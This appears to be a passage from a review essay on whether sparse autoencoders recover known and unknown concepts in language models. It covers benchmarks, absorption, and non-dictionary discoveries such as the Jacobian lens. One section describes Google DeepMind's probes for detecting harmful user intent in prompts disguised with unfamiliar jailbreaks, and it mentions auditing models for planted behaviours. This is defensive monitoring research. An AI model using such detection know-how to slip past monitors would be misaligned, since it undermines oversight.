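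The researchers first used probes, which could predict both methylation and fragment length from the model's activations. They then trained an SAE and used gradients to estimate how much each latent affected the diagnosis. Nine latents accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

The researchers had already probed for fragment length, so the dictionary did not introduce the idea, but it helped to show which property the classifier used. Someone could have tested this without a dictionary, for example by removing the probe's length direction from the activations and measuring how much the diagnosis changed. Goodfire describes the dictionary's contribution as "hypothesis triage", which seems accurate.

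To test the idea outside the network, the researchers calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 DNA regions. They kept 11 of these 2,478 candidates and fitted a simple logistic regression on 81 people. On 25 people from a separate study, the model had an AUROC of 0.78 (95% interval 0.56 to 0.95). A similar model based on methylation scored 0.55 (0.29 to 0.79). The intervals overlap too much to show which model is better. Combining fragment length with methylation and estimates of which cells the DNA came from raised the AUROC to 0.84.

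This is the clearest case here of an interpretability result leading to a prediction that researchers then tested on new people. But Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length could reflect how the studies collected their samples, and nobody has yet shown a biological mechanism. Cancer researchers already use fragment length for early detection, so trying it on another disease was a fairly natural step. Goodfire says nobody had systematically done so for Alzheimer's. If so, the association is new, but the evidence is too thin to support the claim on Goodfire's marketing page *Life Sciences* of a first major natural-science finding from reverse-engineering such a model. Goodfire says validation in larger groups is under way.

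## Known concepts that dictionaries failed to recover

Dictionaries are trained without information about which concepts people have already named, so a dictionary that often lacks latents for known concepts probably also lacks them for many that nobody has thought of. Several groups have therefore started with a known concept and looked for it in a dictionary. In some tests, the concept counts as recovered if one latent or a small group of latents tracks it. In others, strengthening a latent must make the model write about the concept.

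### 113 classification tasks

The largest test of classification comes from Kantamneni and colleagues, who found the full stops in ChatGPT's texts during the same study. Their 113 yes-or-no tasks included whether a headline made the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball and whether a tweet is happy. They ran Gemma 2 9B on each text and passed its activations at the last token through a ready-made SAE. For each task, they ranked the latents by the difference in average strength between positive and negative examples:

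$$d_i = \left|\,\bar z_i^{\,\mathrm{yes}} - \bar z_i^{\,\mathrm{no}}\right|$$

They then trained a logistic regression on the top 16 or 128 latents and compared it with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression on the activations themselves.

With so many methods and tasks, SAE probes would sometimes score best by chance. The researchers therefore chose the method for each task using validation data and measured its performance on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. When training data was plentiful and balanced, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance.

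The researchers had expected SAE probes to help more when the data was poor, since a probe that uses a few meaningful latents should be less affected by bad data than one that uses thousands of raw activation values. They trained probes on as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and mislabeled up to half the examples. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any setting.

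A weak baseline may explain the slight advantage that Anthropic researchers earlier reported for SAE probes on one dataset. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of datasets. The share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, but fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use the whole text.

An SAE probe can score slightly below an ordinary probe and still track the concept well. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The study's win rates therefore show that SAEs rarely improve on ordinary probes, but they are much weaker evidence of how many concepts SAEs lack.

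A latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text, but only 0.64 on French translations of the same text. When the phrase was translated into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. Someone who read its top examples would reasonably label it "living rooms" and miss the French exception.

### 500 concepts from the dictionaries' own labels

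*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering at two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from automatic labels for the SAEs' own latents, so every concept was supposed to have a latent. A language model wrote texts that contained each concept, and harder examples that used a related word in a different sense.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
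|---|---|---|
| Average-difference direction | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Latent chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Latent chosen by its automatic label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA, a fine-tuning method | – | 0.615 |

Latents chosen by their labels detected the concepts poorly, with an average score of 0.695. When the researchers instead used labelled texts to choose the best latent for each concept, the average rose to 0.917, closing about nine-tenths of the gap to the linear probe. Much of the failure therefore came from the labels. Wu and colleagues also partly blame the automatic labels, which often describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

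Bad labels are a serious problem for discovery because someone browsing for surprises has to rely on them or read the underlying examples. Someone who already knows the concept can use labelled texts to find the right latent despite a bad label. The score of 0.917 is weaker evidence of recovery than it looks, since counting words did almost as well.

For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read as fluent English (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

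$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Each steered answer was rated on three scales, and a zero on any of them made its overall score zero. SAEs scored far below prompting and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. But linear probes, which were among the best methods at detecting concepts, steered even worse than SAEs, so poor steering is weak evidence that a dictionary lacks a concept.

### A better way to choose latents for steering

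Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that this test underestimated SAEs because of how its latents were chosen and labelled. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent and tag, they measured how well the share of a post's tokens that activated the latent predicted the tag. They excluded rare tags, using a threshold of 50 posts, and latents with little apparent effect on the model's output. From the rest, they kept the 50 best pairs of a latent and a tag.

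On several forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these latents worked about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA scored 0.58 to 0.60 on this model. SAEs had scored only 0.14 to 0.19 in the original test. Prompting still worked better, with an AxBench score of about 1.07.

This is good evidence that some latents control what their labels describe. It is weaker evidence that dictionaries recover known concepts, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept the best matches, while Wu and colleagues had to use the concepts they had sampled. The new concepts may also have been easier, since prompting worked better on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge that leaving out rare tags may have favoured popular topics, which an SAE is more likely to learn.

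This method can make dictionaries more useful for controlling a model, but it needs a tag before it can find a latent, so it does little to help someone find a concept that nobody has named.

### Harmful intent under new jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a single concept that matters for safety, whether a user intends harm. They wanted a detector that would still work on unfamiliar jailbreaks. The training set had 4,046 prompts, including harmful requests disguised with four jailbreaks. The final test drew prompts from different sources and used two new jailbreaks. It also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous question into capital letters without answering it.

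A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B's activations was nearly perfect, even on new kinds of prompt. The best single SAE latent did worse, although it came close in some cases after the researchers trained the SAE further on chats. Probes on five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but did worse than the activation probe on new ones. The researchers had expected the latent probes to do better there, because a few meaningful latents would not depend on accidental patterns in the training data. They had also used an SAE to remove some of those patterns beforehand, which probably helped the activation probe.

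A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction did only slightly worse than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE evidently preserved most of the relevant information. But it did not represent that information in a few latents that worked on new prompts.

The researchers could not determine why the SAE failed to recover harmful intent. The model may not represent it as a single concept, in which case the linear probe could be combining many others, such as violence and danger. Or the model may have a single concept that the SAE failed to learn. After this and other negative results, the team became less interested in improving SAEs, but still expected SAEs to help people explore puzzling behaviour.

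### Tests with a better answer key

A dictionary can fail a test because the model doesn't use the concept the researchers chose. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) reduced this problem by using a task whose mechanism other researchers had already worked out. In the task, GPT-2 small reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had found in 2022 that some attention heads detect the repeated name and its position, and others then copy the remaining name.

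The task therefore has three attributes: the name that is the answer, the repeated name, and which of them comes first. Makelov and colleagues computed a direction for each value of each attribute by averaging. For sentences in which the answer is Mary, the direction is

$$\mathbf{u}_{\mathrm{answer=Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{a} \mid \mathrm{answer=Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{a}]$$

where **a** is the activation vector of one component, such as an attention head. Adding the three directions for a sentence to the overall average approximately reconstructs its activations. The result is a small dictionary made with full knowledge of the task, and the researchers used it as a standard for SAEs. They checked whether the model could still do the task with an SAE's reconstruction, whether changing a few latents could change one attribute without disturbing the others, and whether the latents'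 labels matched their effects.

SAEs trained on either the task's sentences or ordinary web text had interpretable latents for the task. Some newer kinds of SAE, trained on the task's sentences, could edit the attributes about as well as the supervised directions could. This is the most favourable result for SAEs among these tests, but the conditions were easy because the training data contained little besides these attributes and researchers already knew which task to train on.

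Models trained on board games allow a more complete check, because a program can work out the position from the list of moves and label every square. According to Makelov and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues used such a model to compare latents with supervised features for parts of the board and simple strategic configurations. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest further tests on these models because their true features are known.

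However, researchers can know the position without knowing how the model represents it. If the model represented each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, a dictionary could recover that representation perfectly and still fail a test based on colour. Makelov and colleagues are also concerned that concepts chosen because they make sense to people may not match the model's computation.

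### How a latent comes to miss its concept

One cause is absorption, in which a general latent does not activate on some inputs because a more specific latent represents the general feature there. *A is for Absorption* demonstrates this with the first letters of words. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" as the direction (1, 0) and everything else about the word "short" as (0, 1). If we ignore everything else about "sand", then "sand" is (1, 0) and "short" is (1, 1).

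The dictionary we would like has one latent for each direction, and both are active on "short". Training can instead learn a "short" latent that points along the sum of the two directions, like the combined latent for "the" in physics texts, and reconstructs the word by itself. The S latent must now stay silent on "short", and its encoder can arrange this by computing

$$x_1 - x_2$$

which is 1 for "sand" and 0 for "short". Both dictionaries reconstruct both words exactly, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty because one combined latent covers "short". Training therefore favours the dictionary whose S latent has an unexplained exception.

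In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, one latent identified tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short", where a latent for that word activated instead. The "short" latent's direction was about a fifth as similar to an S probe as the first latent's was, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Switching it off had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When the researchers removed its S component first, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

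In a toy model with four independent properties, an SAE recovered all of them. When one property could occur only together with another, the SAE showed absorption. The researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. Changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not eliminate it. Smith and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs, which use a modified training loss, have made substantial progress on the problem.

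When researchers look for unknown mechanisms, absorption can hide a step that the model uses. An attribution graph for "short" might show only a latent for that word, even though the model also used the word's first letter.

Splitting is usually less harmful. Another SAE had no single latent for words that start with L, but it had one latent for lowercase and another for uppercase. A person can easily recognise these as two halves of one concept, and a probe that uses both recovers it, though a test that allows only one latent would count the concept as partly missing. If a concept that nobody has named split into hundreds of parts, people might never realise that the parts belong together.

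A dictionary may also lack any latent for a concept, as one did for about 40% of the London boroughs that Claude 3 Sonnet could name. Training the dictionary again might recover some of the missing concepts and lose others. Jørgensen and Hansen cite Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs trained on the same data learn different latents.

The shape of a representation can also affect whether a dictionary recovers a concept. An ordinary latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. If a model stores 1, 2 and 3 in order along a straight line, no flat boundary separates 2 from both of the others. If the line bends so that they lie at (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), a boundary at a height of ½ does separate them. The curve for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku also bends, which helps explain how a latent can respond to a middle range of counts. Linear probes have the same limitation, so comparing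 SAEs with them won't reveal concepts that both miss for this reason.

### The defence from unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues accept most of these results but argue that the tests put dictionaries to the wrong use. They first say that researchers supplied the concept in the detection and steering tests where dictionaries did poorly. This is correct, and it is also true of the harmful intent test.

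SAEs should be expected to lose to ordinary probes and to prompting. An SAE's reconstruction cannot contain more information than the original activations, so a probe trained on those activations starts with an advantage. Prompting has an advantage at steering because developers train models to follow instructions. These advantages might explain a narrow loss, but they don't explain the harmful-intent result very well. In that test, a probe on the reconstruction did almost as well as one on the original activations, so lost information was only a small part of the problem.

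They then contrast these failures with successes in which the dictionaries supplied concepts that nobody had specified, citing HypotheSAEs and the attribution graphs of rhyme and addition. However, people chose the prompts for those graphs and, for rhyme, already had both possible answers in mind. The comparison is also uneven, because the benchmarks report averages over 113 tasks or 500 concepts, while Lindsey and colleagues published chosen cases and got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. HypotheSAEs provides better support, because its developers compared it with other methods on the same data.

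Peng and colleagues argue that probes and prompts are poorly suited to producing a list of candidate concepts. Dictionaries do have an advantage over ordinary probes at this task, but their advantage over language models is less clear, since language models were competitive with an SAE at proposing differences between two models' answers.

Their argument is convincing as advice on which tool to use. Researchers should usually train a probe for a concept they can already name, and may have good reason to try a dictionary when they can't. But it doesn't follow that dictionaries recover unknown concepts more reliably than known ones. Whether a concept gets a latent depends on the model, the training data and the training method, not on whether people have thought of it. Absorption affects unnamed concepts in the same way as named ones.

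### What the gap to probes shows

Neel Nanda, who worked on the DeepMind study, said in an exchange with Marks that he would have been content if SAEs had done slightly worse than probes. But he took a large gap to imply that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a real concept in the model or because the SAEs were bad. He said this result was only part of why he had lost confidence in SAEs. Other attempts to use them had failed, and the few successes seemed contrived or came from using SAEs for discovery.

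Marks had already objected that experiments with sparse probes don't test whether a dictionary is complete or its concepts are crisp. In his view, they test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. Even if an SAE broke activations perfectly into understandable parts, a classifier limited to a few of them might not work better on new data than one that uses everything.

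He would consider it a fairer test to let a person choose which latents to keep based on their meanings. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar with a language model, asking OpenAI's o1 to rank eight latents by relevance and then keeping only the best. This raised the AUROC by 0.024 on the French living-room task and by 0.052 on a task about logical entailment, much less than the change in the data had lowered it.

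Marks seems right that a perfect dictionary could do worse than a probe on new data, but his point applies less to the single-latent results. If the SAE had a latent that closely matched harmful intent, the researchers should have found it, because they had labels and searched for the best latent. The gap is reasonable evidence that this dictionary had no such latent, but it can't show whether the model had the concept.

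Another commenter on the DeepMind post describes how a dictionary could score lower than a probe but reveal more about the model. Suppose the model's concept, which the commenter calls "schmarmful intent", has a correlation of 0.98 with harmful intent as the benchmark defines it. A probe trained on the benchmark's labels will learn the benchmark's definition, while a good dictionary should learn the model's concept. The commenter suggests predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse, instead of predicting the labels.

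Che and Li's swaps between known and unknown entities were closer to this kind of test, because they measured how often the model declined to answer. In Gemma 2 2B, a simple average-difference direction reproduced more of the natural difference in behaviour than either of the two latents. This result covers only one behaviour and two latents, but it suggests that the mismatch between human labels and the model's concepts isn't the only reason dictionaries do worse.

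### From missing concepts to missing mechanisms

A mechanism usually involves several concepts, so gaps in a dictionary can accumulate. Suppose each concept has a probability r of appearing as a latent that people can recognise, and that these chances are independent. The share of mechanisms with n concepts in which every concept is visible is then

$$P = r^n$$

If r is 0.6, the share is 60% for one concept, 36% for two and 22% for three. The 0.6 comes from the London boroughs and is only an illustration. We can't get a better estimate from AxBench, because all its concepts came from latents' labels, and neither an AUROC nor the 2.2% win rate against ordinary probes is a recovery rate.

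Dictionaries could recover a smaller share of unanticipated mechanisms than of known concepts. People are more likely to have named common concepts, and dictionaries are more likely to learn them, so unnamed concepts may be harder to recover. Labels are also likely to be worse for concepts without familiar names. On the other hand, a model may not use some of the concepts people choose for tests, which would make dictionaries look worse than they are. Researchers also don't always need to see every step of a mechanism. In the line-break study, dozens of vaguely labelled latents gave them enough of a clue to design further tests.

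A dictionary with many gaps can therefore still lead to discoveries, but failing to find something in it is weak evidence that the model lacks it. If we initially give a concept a 50% chance of being in the model, and a dictionary would reveal it 60% of the time if it were there, then a thorough search that finds nothing lowers the probability only to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5} \approx 29\%$$

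This matters most for "enumerative safety", the hope of checking a complete list of a model's concepts for dangerous ones. Marks thinks people who valued SAEs as a step towards such a list have good reason to be disappointed. He had always treated SAEs as a fancy way of clustering activations. He also thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, it should already be useful when it is vague and approximate.

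## Unanticipated findings made without dictionaries

Dictionaries' record of surprises is hard to judge without knowing what other methods found in the same years. Researchers who used no dictionary also made unexpected findings in neural networks. Some started with an odd behaviour or statistic, while others tested a hypothesis and got a result that went against their expectations.

### Why a model thought 9.11 was bigger than 9.8

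In 2024, several chatbots answered that 9.11 was larger than 9.8. People could notice this mistake without a dictionary, as they could emergent misalignment, but its cause was unclear. Transluce, a non-profit research group, looked for the cause in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B.

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned a language model to describe every neuron in the chat version of that model. On automatic measures, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's. Transluce used them to build an interface that shows which neurons a question activates, groups them by topic and lets the user suppress a group. When the model was asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is larger, the active groups included neurons for dates and for Bible verses. Verse 9:11 comes after 9:8, and 11 September comes after 8 September, so these neurons could push the model towards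 the wrong answer, 9.11. When Transluce suppressed them, the model answered correctly.

The Bible verses are an unexpected detail, because someone guessing the cause might well have suggested dates or software versions instead.

A commenter on *Introducing Transluce*, a letter from the group's founders, describes trying for a while to fix letter-counting errors with an SAE before succeeding with the neuron interface. Llama's answer had been that "berry" contains no r's. The active neurons included groups for currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" can mean rupees, and suppressing them produced the right answer, two. This is a rare report of someone trying both tools on the same problem, but it covers one person's experience with one word, and the fix could have worked for another reason.

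### A few enormous activations

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked at the size of activations and found that a very few were far larger than the others, in some cases 100,000 times larger. In Llama 2 7B, these appeared only in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token of the text and the first full stop or newline.

These values hardly changed with the input, so they carried almost no information about the text, yet the model needed them to work. They acted as constants in its calculations and made other tokens attend to the tokens that carried them. Researchers already had a name, "attention sinks", for tokens that attract attention regardless of their meaning, and people who compress models had already had trouble with outlier activations. It was unexpected that a few nearly constant values caused the sinks.

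Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the effect to a single channel in the input to one MLP. The position of this channel is fixed for a given model. A simplified calculation shows how one number can have such a large effect. In a gated MLP, each neuron multiplies two readings of its input. If one channel has a value m that dwarfs the rest, the two readings for neuron i are about gᵢm and uᵢm, where gᵢ and uᵢ are weights. With **d**ᵢ as the direction that the neuron writes to, the output is roughly

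$$\mathbf{y} \approx m^2 \sum_{i:\,g_i m>0} g_i u_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The sum leaves out neurons whose gates are closed, so doubling m quadruples the output. According to Mao and colleagues, a few of the directions dominate, and these already have the shape of massive activations.

Engineers could also have found the phenomenon by accident. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that activations in Gemma 3 exceeded the largest number a common 16-bit format can store, which led to infinite values and unusable gradients during training.

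A dictionary might have made massive activations harder to notice. An SAE could reconstruct one with a latent that is active on the first token, and a person reading the examples that activate this latent would probably label it "start of text" and not investigate further. The examples don't show the size of the activation, which is what makes it strange.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess programs usually examine possible future moves, but a neural network might also play well by recognising promising patterns on the current board. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested which of these a strong network does. They studied the part of Leela Chess Zero that proposes a move from a single position, without its usual search program. This network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares like a token.

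The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network could solve but a weaker version could not. They then made a small change to each puzzle's position that altered the strong network's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker one's. They patched activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time.

If the network looks ahead, the square where the player's second move will land should affect its choice of first move. In layer 10, patching that square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, averaged only 0.55.

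One attention head often carried information from the square of the later move to the square of the first. Removing a single attention weight, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe also identified with 92% accuracy the square where the player's second move would land, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

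This settled whether the network looks ahead in difficult puzzles, nine months before the rabbit result raised a similar question about poetry. It is less clear how much the network looks ahead in ordinary positions, because the filtering favoured sacrifices, in which the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. The first two moves landed on the same square in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. The results were weaker when the two moves landed on different squares.

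The researchers expected the network to store information about future moves on the squares involved, but the opponent's reply seemed to matter much less than the player's next move. They suggest that the reply may be obvious in most of these puzzles.

Later work on Leela, including *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), has also used patching. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors can override look-ahead in a chess network. If so, the network may work out a good line of play and still choose a different move.

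### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic, which has produced many of the best-known dictionary results, also made the most ambitious finding without a dictionary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., July 2026) reports that Claude models have a small set of representations that they can both describe in words and use for silent reasoning. This resembles global workspace theory, which proposes that information in the brain becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared space that many specialised processes can read. The paper takes no position on whether models have subjective experience.

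The researchers found these representations with a new tool, the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the final layer at the same token and later ones. They averaged this over 1,000 prompts and then translated the result into words:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(\mathbf{h}_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\,\mathbf{h}_\ell)\big)$$

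Here **h** is an activation vector, t′ is the same position as t or a later one, and W_U is the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores. The result is a ranked list of tokens that the activations tend to make the model output, immediately or later. Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction, so every direction is already labeled with a token.

The lens resembles a dictionary in that the researchers approximate an activation as a sum of a few of the lens's directions, usually no more than 25, to separate out the part that belongs to the workspace. But they calculated the directions from the model's gradients rather than training them to reconstruct activations. The directions account for at most 10% of the variance in activations, so optimizing only for good reconstruction would do little to single them out.

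When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the activation's spider component with an ant component changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time.

This success is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had chosen directions that affect the model's output. They therefore built representations of concepts by averaging activations instead of using the lens, and split each representation into a part inside the workspace and a part outside it. The first column of results below shows how often a swap put the new item among the model's five most likely answers when the model had to name something it had thought of. The second shows how often a swap changed the top answer to a two-step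 question as intended.

| What they swapped | Naming an item | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| Part inside the workspace | 59% | 61% |
| Part outside the workspace | 5% | 28% |
| Part outside, with the workspace held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part inside the workspace made up only 6–7% of the variance in the naming test and 10–15% in the other test, but it produced most of the effect. This is good evidence that the lens found something the model uses in reasoning.

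### What the lens adds to the dictionary findings

The lens also revealed rhyme planning without a dictionary. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," it showed "fight" before Sonnet 4.5 began the next line. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it. The step from "rabbit" to "like a" is the same kind of effect, but the researchers already knew about that result, and they give only one example of rhyme planning found with the lens.

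The lens would probably have missed the line-break mechanism. When Sonnet 4.5 continued text with a fixed line width, no character counts appeared in the lens, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the line was, the counts appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model evidently uses the count in both tasks, but the count enters the workspace only when the model is asked about it. The dictionary had found the count in Claude 3.5 Haiku while that model was breaking lines.

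Sparse autoencoders had a supporting role in the workspace study. The researchers used them to estimate what share of the model's representations lie in the workspace. At the layer with the highest share, about 15% of latents did, after excluding those that directly drive the next word. Many of the rest tracked details such as the first digit of a page range in a citation. In some layers, the latents that best matched the workspace had a stronger effect on the next MLP than the lens directions. The researchers think these latents may capture the workspace more accurately because, unlike the lens, they aren't limited to concepts with single-token names.

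They also had an automated investigator check 18 claims about what Claude Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts, using either the lens or an SAE. It did slightly better overall with the lens, but the correct answers came from natural language autoencoders, so this was not an independent test of either tool.

### How surprising was the workspace?

The idea of a global workspace came from neuroscience. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* credits a model by Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux with inspiring much of the work. Other researchers had already linked the middle layers of language models to this theory, or changed a model's answer by editing an unspoken intermediate step. The main claim therefore settles an open question if other groups can reproduce it.

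The researchers had searched only for representations that the model could put into words. They write that these, "rather surprisingly", also had the other properties of a workspace. The difference between using a character count and reporting it is also unexpected.

This is less surprising than a test result that contradicts what researchers expected, as happened in the rhyme study. Researchers found without a dictionary that small networks add numbers by rotating around a circle, which shows that studying a simple task closely can reveal a surprising mechanism.

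### Why nobody can count surprises fairly

These cases show that other methods can produce surprises, but not how often they do. A fair comparison would divide the number of surprises from each method by the effort spent on that method. If 200 searches with dictionaries produced ten surprises and 20 searches with patching produced five, the published record would contain twice as many surprises from dictionaries, even though each patching search was five times as likely to produce one.

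Researchers seldom report how much effort they spent. Jenner and colleagues say that all their chess experiments took about a day of computing, but that excludes the time people spent developing the ideas or trying things that failed. The amount of computing is also hard to compare between methods. The Jacobian lens used 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, or about a millionth of the 136 billion tokens used to train OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4o. But the lens needs many more calculations per token, and researchers can reuse an SAE in later studies.

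Failed searches are even harder to count. The line-break team described how it started with probes and failed, and Lindsey and colleagues estimated how often their graphs were useful, but such reports are unusual. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that they could not make sense of some lens readouts and had not measured how often this happened. Someone who plots the sizes of a model's activations and sees nothing odd is unlikely to write a paper about it. The four cases here are well-known successes, so they have the same bias as the published attribution graphs.

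It can also be unclear which method led to a finding. The line-break study, for example, used probes as well as a dictionary. Wes Gurnee was first author on both that study and the workspace paper, so some of the success may be due to the researchers and their access to Anthropic's models. A widely used method will also produce more surprises, even if it isn't especially good at finding them.

A better comparison would give similar teams the same models and the same number of hours, but assign each a different method. The teams would report every search, and judges would grade the findings without knowing which method produced them. AuditBench did something similar, but only for planted behaviours.
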